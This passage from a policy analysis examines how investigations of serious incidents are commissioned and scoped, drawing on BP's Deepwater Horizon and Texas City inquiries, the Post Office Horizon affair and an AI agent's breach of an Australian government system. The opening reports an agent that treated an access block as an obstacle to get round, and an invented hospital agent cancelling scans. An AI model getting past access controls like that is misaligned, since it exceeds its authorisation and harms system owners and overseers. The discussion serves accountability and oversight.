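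PM&C's *Terms of Reference* asked whether existing laws, governance and information-sharing were adequate to prepare for and respond to a cyber incident involving AI. The review was to make recommendations on reporting rules, government roles, the duties of AI firms, whether penalties were strong enough to deter such incidents, and how to strengthen government systems. These questions are reasonable, given that a government agency took five days to confirm what a stranger had reported by email, but none of them concerns why the agent acted as it did.

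Parliament set up a joint committee on AI in August, before anyone in Canberra knew of the breach. On 6 October the committee heard Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, noted that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was absent. Kwon apologised and described new monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if a model uses the internet in ways it shouldn't. Six days later the committee sent the prime minister a letter with its early advice, which also dealt with copyright. Among other things, the committee wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

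On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the rapid review's recommendations. One was to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including "misaligned behaviour", which would cover the breach regardless of the damage it caused. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) describes another, which was to explore ways to support near-miss reporting, such as protecting developers who disclose near misses. The recommendations create no duty and set no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government has not published the review's findings and that Albanese suggested national security was the reason.

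The fullest public account of who knew what, and when, came from a senator's request rather than from any of these inquiries. Fatima Payman of Western Australia asked for the correspondence, and on 23 November a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages.

Nobody outside OpenAI had the task of finding out why the agent treated an access block as an obstacle to get round, why the company's controls didn't stop it, or why no alarm went off in June. The committee could ask Kwon, but a hearing provides an executive's answers, not the agent's transcripts. OpenAI may well have answered these questions internally, but other developers who run similar agents can learn only as much of the answers as it chooses to tell them.

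Albanese called the breach's direct implications "minor", and the evidence so far suggests he is probably right. The breach received this much attention because the victim was a government and the website's name included "Medicare". If the same agent had entered a plumbing wholesaler's server, OpenAI might have sent the same email, but a parliamentary hearing would have been very unlikely, even though investigators could have learned just as much about the agent from that case.

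### A board that could choose its subjects

A government can let a board choose its cases instead of relying on triggers. The United States tried this with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in February 2022 on President Biden's orders. Its fifteen members came from federal agencies and private companies, with a senior department official as chair and a Google executive as deputy chair. The board was to meet after the most serious cyber incidents, or whenever the president or the secretary of homeland security asked it to.

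Biden's order also named the board's first subject, the SolarWinds breach. Russian intelligence officers had hidden malicious code in an update to widely used network software and used it to enter several federal departments in 2020. The board never reviewed the breach. The department instead assigned it first to review a flaw in Log4j, a free software component, and defended the choice by saying that others had already studied SolarWinds closely. The Log4j review had merits, and a trigger based on harm might never have selected it, because the board found no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw. But the SolarWinds attackers had also exploited weaknesses in Microsoft's systems for verifying users, and critics argue that reviewing the breach could have exposed these weaknesses years earlier.

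The board eventually investigated Microsoft, after hackers linked to China broke into the email accounts of senior American officials in the summer of 2023 by forging credentials with a stolen Microsoft key. Its April 2024 report concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. The board had no power to compel evidence, yet it found the kind of organisational cause that the accident boards in the previous section seldom identified.

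In January 2025, at the start of President Trump's second term, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board. The board had been examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies and never finished the review. Because the choice of cases was discretionary, the board could review a flaw that had done little visible damage, but officials could also pass over the case it was created to review. A fixed duty to investigate certain events would have made it harder to pass over that case, but the department could still have dismissed the board's members.

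### How broad a trigger should be

The Medicare breach supports a broad trigger that covers any agent that enters an outside system without permission, whatever the damage. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents, so developers may resist less than one might expect. The main objection is that large numbers of reports could easily burden the authority that receives them. Sidhu and colleagues describe how alerts already do this to the staff who check AI systems.

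The strength of the objection depends on staffing. Suppose, in another invented example, that a broad trigger brings in 10,000 reports a year, that 20 of them contain an early warning of something grave, and that each takes an analyst an hour to read. Six analysts can read them all and find the 20 warnings. A narrow trigger based on harm brings in 100 reports and catches 5 of the 20. The broad trigger therefore yields 15 more warnings for five or six extra salaries, which looks cheap. But an office with one analyst can read only about 1,700 reports a year. A random selection of that size would contain three or four of the warnings on average, fewer than the narrow trigger would have caught.

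Part of the answer is to group reports of failures that share a cause, as the EU's financial rules do. If 10,000 reports fall into 1,000 groups, a single analyst can look at one report from each. This works only if someone sorts the reports correctly, and new kinds of failure are the easiest to misclassify. The financial rules also use thresholds that a firm can measure within hours, such as 100,000 affected customers or a disruption of more than 24 hours. An equivalent for agents might be whether the agent got past an access control that its developer had not authorised it to test. The developer can usually determine this from the transcript, without waiting to learn who was harmed.

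Reporting and investigating also need separate thresholds. A developer can easily send a short notice about every unauthorised entry it finds, but a full investigation takes months and the time of scarce experts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends pairing mandatory reporting with an independent investigative agency, which could uncover facts that are not apparent when a company files its report. The agency would have to leave most reported incidents uninvestigated. It could still investigate a few apparently minor ones at random, because otherwise nobody would find out whether the incidents it skipped were as minor as they looked.

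## Who commissions the investigation

An agency like the one CSET proposes would be independent of AI developers, but "independent" can mean several things. When the oil company BP investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion, it chose the investigators, paid them and put its own head of safety in charge. BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* (2010) describes the investigation as independent, in the sense that the team worked apart from the BP staff handling the oil spill. That separation was useful, since people fighting a leak have little time to investigate how it began, but it didn't make the team independent of BP.

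### Six parts of independence

An investigation's independence depends on who appoints the investigators, who pays, who employs them, who can end the work, who can compel evidence and who owns the report. An investigation can be independent in some of these respects but not others.

Different people often appoint, pay and employ an investigator. A British minister appoints the chair of a statutory inquiry and the minister's department pays for it, but a retired judge who chairs one may want nothing further from either. The partners of a law firm are not employees of the company that hires them, but they may hope it will hire them again. Sometimes the people who ask for an investigation don't fund it. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, two leaders of a US House of Representatives committee asked the Chemical Safety Board, the federal accident board for the chemical industry, to investigate.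 Congress provided no extra money, so the board had to carry out the largest investigation in its history on its usual budget.

The power to end an investigation gets less attention, perhaps because commissioners seldom use it. Under the Inquiries Act, a minister who wants to stop an inquiry before it reports must consult the chair and give Parliament the reasons. A company that has hired a firm to investigate can usually just give notice under the contract.

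An investigator can be independent of the company and still lack the power to compel evidence. President Obama appointed a national commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster that was independent of BP. Congress did not give the commission subpoena power, the legal power to demand documents and testimony, so it had to ask BP for its records.

Finally, whoever owns the report decides whether to publish it. BP's investigators wrote on the first page of their report that any decision to release it was BP's responsibility. By contrast, members of a research centre on catastrophic risk formed the Deepwater Horizon Study Group themselves, and could therefore publish its *Final Report on the Investigation of the Macondo Well Blowout* (2011) without an oil company's permission.

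The table shows the usual arrangements, though individual cases vary.

| Kind of investigation | Who appoints | Who pays | Who employs the investigators | Who can end it | Power to compel evidence? | Who owns the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own team | The company | The company | Mostly the company | The company | Only over its own staff and records | The company |
| Hired firm or panel | The company | The company | The firm, or nobody | The company | No | Usually the company |
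| Researchers whom a company admits | Their own organisation | Their own organisation | Their own organisation | The company, by withdrawing access | No | The researchers, though the company may remove passages |
| Self-appointed researchers | Themselves | Their institutions or donors | Their institutions | Themselves or their funders | No | The researchers |
| US presidential commission | The president | The federal government | The commission | The president | Only if Congress grants it | The commission |
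| British statutory inquiry | A minister | The minister's department | The inquiry | The minister, after consulting the chair | Yes | The minister or the chair publishes it |
| US Chemical Safety Board | The president, with the Senate's consent | Congress | The board | Congress, by law or by withholding money | Yes, through the courts if necessary | The board |

### Three investigations of one blowout

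On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, were closing off an oil well called Macondo so that it could be used for production later. BP was the operator and had designed the well, Transocean owned the rig and employed the drilling crew, and Halliburton had supplied the cement meant to seal the bottom. The cement failed, and BP's supervisors and the crew misread a pressure test that should have revealed this. The crew then replaced the heavy drilling mud, which was holding the oil and gas down, with lighter seawater. Gas reached the rig and exploded. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed with blades that could cut the pipe, did not seal the well. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days.

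BP's exploration subsidiary asked for an investigation within 24 hours of the accident. Mark Bly, the company's head of safety and operations, led it, and the terms of reference followed on 23 April. Under these terms, the team had to analyse the sequence of events, the reasons for the release of oil and gas, the explosions and fire, and the efforts to control the flow. It also had to identify the critical factors and their underlying causes. The team did not examine the sinking of the rig or the response to the spill. According to slides that BP (2010) prepared for a briefing in May, the team had about 70 people, including legal support.

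The team had no power over other companies. It published its report on 8 September, 141 days after the explosion, with eight key findings about the cement, the pressure test, the crew's slow reaction, the route the gas took through the rig, the fire and gas system and the blowout preventer. The only BP employees mentioned in the summary of these findings are the supervisors on the rig who misread the test. The analysis was mostly limited to the rig crew, the contractors and the engineering of this one well. The investigators acknowledged that BP might want to examine "potential systemic issues" beyond the scope of their work.

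The investigation team's recommendations went further than its findings. The team asked BP to write clearer standards for cementing, train its drilling staff better, follow up its rig audits and supervise its contractors more closely. In *How the BP Commission Dropped the Ball* (Harvard Business Review, January 2011), Ben Heineman called these recommendations a "searing indictment" of how BP had worked before the explosion. The team cautioned in its report that making a recommendation about a matter did not mean it considered that matter a cause. BP's managers could therefore learn what to repair from the recommendations, but the list of causes contained much less about management.

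Obama's executive order of 21 May told the national commission to examine the root causes of the disaster and recommend ways to make offshore drilling safer. The commission had to report within six months of its first meeting on 12 July. It relied on the companies' cooperation for evidence. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) concludes that all the technical failures can be traced to management errors by BP, Halliburton and Transocean. For example, BP kept changing its plans for the well until the last minute and did not adequately supervise its contractors. Chief counsel Fred Bartlit and his team also found that the offshore regulator's rules had little relevance to the problems behind the blowout, and that its staff lacked the training to judge the project's risks.

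The commissioners applied these findings to the whole industry. William Reilly, one of the two chairs, asked whether BP alone had blundered or the industry had become complacent. The University of Alaska Anchorage's *Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo blowout cause* (2011) quotes his answer: "I reluctantly conclude we have a system-wide problem." He reasoned that Transocean and Halliburton had both failed, and that both worked in almost every ocean.

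The Chemical Safety Board investigated the blowout from July 2010 to April 2016. House committee leaders had asked it to examine BP's safety culture, decision-making and oversight of contractors, and to compare the blowout with the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which the board had already investigated. The board could issue subpoenas, and it collected almost a million documents from 24 companies and other parties.

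The Chemical Safety Board's analysis covered higher levels of authority than the other two. The summary volume of its *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) covers the rig crew, both companies' management, BP's board of directors, the rules on what companies must disclose to shareholders, the regulator and the industry's own standards. At the time of the blowout, none of BP's independent directors had a professional background in offshore drilling. BP and Transocean both measured personal injury rates and rewarded low ones, but neither gave the same attention to the risk of a major accident.

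### Why the three investigations differed

Who commissioned each investigation does not explain all these differences, and it probably has nothing to do with the clearest factual disagreement, which is whether the blowout preventer's automatic system worked after the explosion. That system should have cut the pipe and closed the well. BP's team concluded that it very likely failed, because one of its two control units had weak batteries and the other had a faulty valve. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that it most likely worked. According to the board, the valve was miswired in a way that would have made its two coils cancel each other out, but a drained battery probably disabled one coil and let the other work alone. The blades then closed on a pipe that had buckled off-centre, so they could not seal the well.

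The two explanations call for different repairs. Better maintenance would deal with weak batteries, but buckling can threaten even a well-maintained preventer, so the board suggested changing the order in which crews close the preventer's parts. BP's team published its report before anyone had finished testing the recovered device, and listed the examinations it would have made if it had had access. The national commission also reported before the tests were finished, and Bartlit's team declined to say whether the preventer had failed. The team thought its other findings would stand either way, because gas had already passed the preventer when the crew activated it, and the first explosions would have happened even if the preventer had worked.

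Who commissioned the investigation does seem to have affected the testing of the cement. BP's investigators could not obtain Halliburton's products and had to test an imitation of the mixture. The national commission had no more power to demand cement materials than BP's team did, but Halliburton gave it samples, which Chevron, another oil company, helped to test. A contractor would understandably be more willing to help a presidential commission than a company that might soon blame it in court. Halliburton later complained of "substantial omissions and inaccuracies" in BP's report, and a Transocean spokesman called the report "self-serving", according to ProPublica's *BP Internal Report vs. What We Already Know*.

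The commissioner's influence is clearest in what BP's team left out about management. BP's own policy said that accident investigations should try to identify systemic management failures. At a civil trial in 2013, Bly testified that he and Tony Hayward, BP's chief executive at the time of the explosion, had obtained an exception to this policy and decided at the outset not to attempt a broader investigation. The Associated Press reported that Bly's reasons included possible litigation, other investigations and the involvement of other companies. He also said that without the other companies' staff and records, his team lacked enough information for a systemic evaluation.

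This last reason explains only part of the omission. BP's team could not reconstruct Transocean's management without Transocean's help, but it could have examined the cost and schedule pressure on the project through BP's own budgets, emails and managers. According to the BBC, a lawyer for the plaintiffs noted that the project was $60 million over budget and a month behind schedule, with each extra day costing another $1 million. Asked about the overruns, Bly said he did not recall them "being part of our discussions". Possible litigation gave BP a reason not to examine that pressure, and an outside commissioner would not have had that reason.

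The inquiry was also under time pressure. In September 2010, Bly told a National Academy of Engineering panel that it was geared to finding things BP could address in the short term, according to Press Herald's *Gaps noted in BP's internal spill probe* (2010). This resembles the stop rule that Lundberg and colleagues found among Swedish investigators, who tended to stop at causes with a practical remedy. This focus may explain why the team said so little about the regulator. If BP had only wanted to shift blame, it could easily have blamed the officials who had approved its plans.

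The national commission was independent of BP, but Heineman complained that its 306-page report contained barely a word about the role of BP's board and senior management. The commission was free to examine that role, but it had six months and concentrated on the well, the regulator and the state of the industry. The Chemical Safety Board took nearly six years, had studied BP before, and had a request from Congress that specifically mentioned corporate culture. It could also read the other reports before finishing its own. Its earlier overview, *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), said that the agency would generally leave aside issues those reports had already covered well. If it had been the first to investigate, it might have spent much more of its time on the well's cement.

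### The Post Office and Second Sight

BP let its investigators finish. In the British Post Office affair, the commissioner ended the work while the investigators were becoming more critical.

From 1999, Britain's state-owned Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster who ran the branch, and it prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. Many blamed the software. In 2012, under pressure from a group of members of Parliament, the Post Office hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants, to advise on whether Horizon and its training and support had systemic problems. The MPs and the subpostmasters' campaign accepted the choice of firm, but the Post Office paid it, held most of the evidence and could end the contract.

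In its interim report of July 2013, Second Sight said it had so far found no system-wide problems with the software. It also described two defects that the Post Office had disclosed to it, which had affected 76 branches, and criticised how the Post Office supported subpostmasters and investigated shortfalls. In public, the Post Office emphasised the more favourable finding, that there was no evidence so far of system-wide problems. Second Sight went on to examine individual cases for a mediation scheme. In February 2015 one of its directors, Ian Henderson, told a parliamentary committee that the Post Office had not handed over the complete prosecution files the firm needed.

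The following month, the Post Office gave Second Sight notice and closed the independently chaired group that oversaw the mediation scheme. In April, the firm completed one more report, which criticised the Post Office for going to court before establishing why money appeared to be missing.

In December 2019, the High Court found that bugs in the Post Office's Horizon software could cause, and had caused, false shortfalls. The government set up an inquiry in 2020 under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, at first without the power to compel evidence. It became a statutory inquiry in June 2021, after the Court of Appeal had quashed 39 convictions in a single judgment. Williams could then require Post Office executives, engineers from the supplier Fujitsu, lawyers and former ministers to give evidence, and the Post Office could not dismiss him.

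Those powers came after people had already gone to prison or lost their homes. The Post Office already knew of the two defects when Second Sight described them in 2013, seven years before the government ordered an inquiry. Second Sight was willing to criticise the Post Office, its client, but it could not force the Post Office to hand over files and could not continue once the Post Office lost patience.

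### OpenAI's board and WilmerHale

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the company agreed to bring him back under a largely new board. Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, formed a special committee, which hired the American law firm WilmerHale in December.

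OpenAI described WilmerHale's task as a review of the events concerning Altman's dismissal as chief executive and the removal of Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary of the results, in March 2024. According to the summary, the old board acted because it had lost trust in Altman, and it rushed the decision without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances.

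The mandate covered Altman's dismissal, but not whether OpenAI tested its models well enough before release, or whether a board could supervise a company whose staff and investors were ready to follow the chief executive elsewhere. The summary also left open whether Altman had misled the directors, although the old board had given his lack of candour as its reason for dismissing him.

WilmerHale's finding about safety concerns describes only why the directors acted, not whether the company had safety problems. In May 2024 Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, said that on several occasions he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Her account doesn't necessarily contradict the finding, because a director can lose trust in an executive over what he says about safety without believing that any particular product is dangerous.

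Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the agreement that brought Altman back, so a finding that he had to leave would have reopened the crisis they were there to settle. But they were also about to supervise him and had good reason to want to know whether they could trust him. Outsiders can't tell whether either motive influenced the review without seeing the evidence. They can see that the new board chose a question about the old board's decision, and that an AI regulator would have learned little from the answer even if OpenAI had published all of it.

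### Does the investigator favour the commissioner?

People who distrust commissioned investigations usually argue from four premises: the commissioner prefers some findings to others, the investigators know which ones, the commissioner controls something the investigators want (such as a fee, future work or access to evidence), and the investigators let this affect what they look for or what they write. If all four are true, the findings will tend to favour the commissioner.

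Commissioners usually have preferences about the findings, but they don't always want a favorable report. In 2014 General Motors hired Anton Valukas, a lawyer whose firm had long worked for the company, to find out why it had taken more than a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch linked to at least 13 deaths. Mary Barra had been chief executive for only a few weeks when the recall began. A harsh account of what had gone wrong before she took over could help her change the company, and Valukas gave her one, describing years in which engineers and lawyers passed the problem around. Barra dismissed 15 employees. A company's leaders, engineers and lawyers can want different findings, so it matters which of them commissions the investigation.

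Investigators almost always know what their client would prefer, but some have little to gain from pleasing it. After the Texas City explosion, the Chemical Safety Board urged BP to set up an independent panel on safety at its American refineries. BP appointed one under James Baker, a former US secretary of state who did not need more work from oil companies. BP could comment on the accuracy of the draft, but the panel alone was responsible for the final text. The panel's January 2007 report criticised the refineries' safety systems, BP's management and the directors' oversight.

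The weakest part of the argument is the claim that investigators who depend on a client yield to it. Second Sight was a small firm with a large client, yet its reports became more critical over time, so dependence does not reliably produce agreement.

These cases show that commissioned investigators can be candid, but not how often they are. Outsiders mostly know about the commissioned reports that companies published or failed to keep secret. If companies keep embarrassing reports private, the published ones will make investigators seem less critical than they were. Investigators who quietly drop an awkward line of inquiry leave little evidence of it, so these omissions are hard to count.

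How high a report's criticism reaches is also informative. Valukas severely criticized staff below the top of GM but found that Barra, the chief executive, had not known of the defect until shortly before the recall. That may be true. BP's 2010 team found faults on the rig but left out the company's management system. If blame stopped just below the commissioner in many reports, that would be suspicious, but a single case proves very little.

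The most useful comparison is between the Baker panel and the Bly investigation, because BP commissioned both. The panel's charter asked about corporate safety oversight, and the panel criticised the board. Bly's terms concerned one accident, BP's leaders had waived the search for systemic failures, and his team's findings stopped much lower in the organisation. The cases also differ in other ways, since Bly was a BP executive and his investigation faced far more litigation over a single event. Still, the contrast can be explained without assuming that an investigator was dishonest. It seems more likely that commissioners influence which questions investigators ask than that they distort the answers. This claim is weaker than the original argument but harder to refute.

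Hiring more eminent investigators will not fix a scope that is too narrow. If an AI developer asks a respected law firm only whether its staff broke company rules, an honest investigation may find that nobody did without examining the rules themselves.

### What internal investigators do better

Internal investigations are still worth keeping. BP's report came out four months before the national commission's and more than five years before the Chemical Safety Board's final volumes. During those years, other rigs were drilling with similar equipment. BP's investigators also briefed the people trying to stop the leak, shared early findings with the US government, and produced recommendations detailed enough for BP's engineers to act on.

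Internal investigators also know the technology and the people. They don't need months to find out which engineer approved a change, and staff may speak more freely to a colleague than to a federal lawyer. AI developers have the same advantages. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident shows how much an insider can contribute, because it explained why the company's safeguards had failed.

Outside investigators benefit from this work too. BP gave the national commission the documents behind its own report, and many members of its well team met Bartlit's staff repeatedly. Bartlit's team said BP's report had helped them, although the two reports differed in scope, purpose and conclusions. In the Swedish hospital case, the later investigators largely repeated the hospital's account of the causes. Bartlit's team avoided this, probably because they did their own interviews and had been told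 to look for root causes.

Lessons from internal investigations may not spread, even within one company. Before the Macondo blowout, Transocean had two incidents on rigs outside the United States in which gas got above the blowout preventer. Its investigators noticed gaps between company policy and what crews did, but according to the Chemical Safety Board, Transocean did not correct them across the company. The Macondo crew never learned of important lessons from a recent near miss on another Transocean rig. On 8 March 2010, the Macondo crew were slow to respond to gas or oil entering the well, but BP did not use its incident reporting system to look for the underlying causes.

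A company's interests can also show in how it words the task. Transocean's interim internal report, *Deepwater Horizon Incident* (2010), gives the investigators two purposes: to find the root causes and to review the evacuation, including "the rig layout that allowed for an evacuation". Most of the people on board got off, so the description was accurate, but it gave the investigators part of a conclusion about the layout before they started work.

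### When governments investigate themselves

Governments have similar conflicts, which are hard to avoid in a regulated industry. The Minerals Management Service, the federal offshore regulator, approved BP's procedure for closing off the Macondo well on 16 April 2010, four days before the explosion. The service then began investigating the blowout jointly with the Coast Guard. During the investigation, the government reorganised the service as the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement. The bureau's *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011) was therefore the work of an agency whose predecessor had approved BP's procedure.

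The agency was willing to criticise the industry. PBS's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Report Fingers BP's Safety Lapses* reported its conclusion that BP's decisions to save money or time without considering contingencies had contributed to the blowout. But a commentary from Harvard's Belfer Center complained that the report did not deal with accountability above lower operational managers. The national commission is a better source on the regulator's own part in the disaster. The president appointed its members, yet they wrote that complacency had affected government as well as industry, and Bob Graham, the other chair, said that regulators had lacked "the capacity and will" to demand high safety standards.

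The British government had a financial interest in the Post Office inquiry because it owned the company and would have to pay much of the compensation. Services Australia helped lead the review of the Medicare breach, and a senior homeland security official chaired the US Cyber Safety Review Board. Officials often have knowledge that an investigation needs, but they can give evidence without having a say in the conclusions. Making them investigators is harder to justify when their own decisions may be among the causes.

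Bartlit's team recommended a standing body to investigate future offshore accidents, with the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, as a possible model. The team said the body should have subject expertise, investigative experience, a clear mandate and the power to compel evidence, and should focus on facts rather than legal liability. The team also said that its own lack of subpoena power had not meaningfully hindered it, but the members of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill wrote in the foreword to their recommendations that this lack had "no doubt complicated" the chief counsel's work.

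A standing board can still have trouble using its powers. Transocean denied that the Chemical Safety Board had jurisdiction over the blowout and did not fully answer subpoenas from 2010 and 2011. It began to comply only in 2013, and the following year an appeals court upheld the five subpoenas by two votes to one, as the Southeast Texas Record reported. A new AI board should expect a similar challenge from the first developer that does not want to cooperate, so the law that creates it needs to state clearly which companies and systems it covers.

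The power to compel evidence also does not protect a board from the government that funds it. In June 2026, the Trump administration wanted to close the Chemical Safety Board while it was investigating chemical disasters in West Virginia, according to Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*.

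## What the terms of reference include and exclude

Commissioners such as BP shape an investigation's questions mainly through the terms of reference. The document may be only a few lines long, and its limits are easy to overlook because they are written as ordinary phrases that don't look like exclusions.

The board of the invented hospital might write: "Establish why the scheduling agent cancelled sixty follow-up scans on 13 and 14 June, and report to us within four weeks." This instruction is narrower than it sounds. It contains one question about one system on two dates, sets a deadline, and by implication covers only one organisation. It doesn't specify how far the investigators should trace the causes, whether they may recommend anything, or what happens if they find that the trouble began elsewhere.

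### The parts of the document

The question matters most, because investigators can answer it fully and still miss what a reader needs. The hospital asked why the agent cancelled the scans, and investigators can explain that without finding out why nobody noticed for four months. A list of questions, such as the seven that METR and Redwood worked from in 2026, lets readers check the answers one by one, but investigators may feel less free to pursue something that isn't on the list.

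Terms of reference limit an investigation by date, system and organisation. The two dates in the hospital's terms exclude the spring, when the hospital switched off the approval step. The terms cover only the scheduling agent, which leaves out the mailbox where the weekly list of cancellations went unread. If the investigators may question only hospital staff, they can't ask the supplier why it took a shorter waiting list as a sign that its product worked.

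The terms can also set the level of cause to investigate. The hospital could ask for the direct cause, which might be the manager's Friday instruction, or for the conditions that made such an instruction dangerous. A request for the direct cause alone works like a stop rule that the commissioner has chosen in advance. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Fact Sheet* describes the board's job as investigating root causes. In 2018, however, some of the board's investigators protested that managers wanted to move to a "simple direct cause investigation", according to a document on the website of PEER, a group that supports public employees who work on the environment. An investigator would assess an accident for a few days, they complained, and the board would then publish the likely cause. This is one side of a workplace dispute. The board had 12 investigators left out of 20, according to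 the same document, so its managers may have seen few other ways to cover the accidents.

Permission to recommend is separate from permission to investigate. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) calls safety recommendations the most important product of its investigations, and they may address weaknesses not directly connected to the probable cause. Without permission to recommend, the hospital's investigators could show that the waiting-list figure had misled everyone, but they could not ask the health authority to change it.

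A short deadline can narrow an inquiry even if the rest of its terms of reference are broad. Four weeks would be enough to read the agent's transcript and interview the manager, but probably not to get design records from a reluctant supplier.

Finally, terms of reference need a procedure for widening the scope, because the commissioner writes them when least is known about the event. Without one, investigators who learn in the third week that the health authority's bonus rewarded short waiting lists can do little more than mention it.

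### Two inquiries into Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that makes ingredients for petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours while the outlet valve, which should have been open, was closed. The tower overflowed and the liquid shot out of a vent stack. An idling truck probably ignited the vapour, and the explosions killed 15 people and injured 180. Everyone who died was in or near office trailers that BP had placed close to the unit.

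The U.S. Chemical Safety Board began investigating the next day. In August 2005 it issued its first urgent recommendation, which called for an independent panel. BP sent the panel's charter and proposed procedures to the Board, so someone outside the company saw the panel's terms at the start.

Under its charter, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), better known as the Baker Panel, was to make a "thorough, independent, and credible assessment" of BP's safety culture and its corporate oversight of safety at five American refineries. The panel was not to "affix blame or apportion responsibility for any past event" or duplicate the Chemical Safety Board's search for the root causes of the explosion. The charter did not cover environmental issues or general site security.

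The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had no charter specific to the Texas City refinery explosion and set the scope itself, within its standing mandate. According to its report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the Board examined BP's safety performance at Texas City, the role of BP's top management in London, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that oversees worker safety.

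| | Baker Panel | Chemical Safety Board |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How effective were BP's safety culture and oversight? | What caused the explosion? |
| Evidence | More than 700 interviews, a survey of 7,451 workers, over 340,000 pages | 370 interviews, over 30,000 documents, equipment tests, blast modelling |
| Why the tower overflowed | Outside the charter | Closed valve, false level readings, a failed alarm, poor communication, tired and poorly trained operators |
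| BP's management | Took low injury rates as a sign of safety and gave too little leadership on preventing major accidents | Also relied on injury rates, and cut budgets without assessing the effect on safety |
| BP's other US refineries | Serious weaknesses in safety culture at all five | No detailed findings |
| The regulator | No findings | OSHA carried out very few thorough inspections and had too few specialists |
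| Published | January 2007 | March 2007 |

Either report alone could have misled a reader. The panel found that workers and managers tolerated serious departures from safe practice at every refinery it visited, but someone who read only the Chemical Safety Board's report might have thought Texas City was unusually bad. The panel's report left out that the tower's gauge showed less than nine feet of liquid, and falling, while the real level climbed to 158 feet. A rival refinery could have used that fact the same week to check its own gauges.

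Both inquiries found that BP's executives had mistaken low rates of personal injury, such as from slips and falls, for evidence that the refineries were unlikely to explode. Their agreement is stronger evidence than the agreement of the Swedish hospital investigations, because the two teams asked different questions and gathered much of their own evidence. The inquiries did have some ties, since the board had called for the panel and one panel member, Isadore Rosenthal, had formerly sat on the board.

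BP also investigated the explosion and published its report in December 2005. According to EHS Today, a trade magazine on workplace safety, BP stressed that its staff had failed to follow established procedures. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) agreed that the operators had departed from the procedures, but it also examined data from five years of earlier startups. It found such departures in almost all of them, and reported that BP had neither investigated them nor updated the instructions. An investigator who studied only the morning of the explosion could easily have concluded that a few people broke the rules. Because the Board studied a longer period, it could see that hardly anyone had been following them, a problem that calls for new procedures and better equipment more than for discipline.

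The panel's charter had its clearest effect on the question of money. The panel said it had not gathered enough information to conclude whether BP ever intentionally withheld resources for safety to save money. VOA reported this as finding "nothing to indicate" that managers had deliberately shortchanged safety, which sounds much more like an acquittal. But the panel was not allowed to apportion responsibility for the past, so it had little reason to look for evidence of intent. The Chemical Safety Board investigated the effects of the cuts, which also leaves the question of intent open. It found that a 25% cut in fixed spending that BP ordered in 1999 had reduced staffing and training, and that cost-cutting by BP and the previous owner had left the refinery vulnerable to a catastrophe.

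The charter's most damaging limit may have been its restriction to "U.S. refineries", because the explosion had exposed a weakness in how the whole company measured safety. In 2004, BP's own auditors had found common safety deficiencies in 35 of its business units around the world, but nobody asked the panel whether BP's drilling operations had similar weaknesses. Three years after the panel reported, the Macondo well blew out, and the Chemical Safety Board again found that BP had paid more attention to personal injury rates than to the risk of a major accident. A wider charter might not have prevented the blowout, since the panel might have missed the problem or BP might have ignored its advice.

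### How the Columbia board got a wider mandate

The Chemical Safety Board modelled its work at Texas City on the investigation of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up over the United States on 1 February 2003 with seven astronauts on board. NASA activated an investigation board within two hours, under a plan it had drawn up after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986. Under the plan, the board had to find the "actual or probable causes" and recommend ways to prevent another accident, wording that did not exclude management. But the original charter also set a schedule, required the board to use NASA's standard procedures, and provided for NASA to oversee or review the work.

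Members of Congress objected. In a letter quoted by Spaceflight Now, several asked President Bush for a mandate covering "contributory causes, management issues, and pressures on the system". SpaceRef's *Hearing Charter*, a briefing for a joint congressional hearing, listed among its key questions whether the board would limit itself to the immediate technical causes. Ten days after the accident, NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, deleted the references to NASA oversight and the completion schedule, according to *NASA adjusts independent panel after Congressional criticism* (2003).

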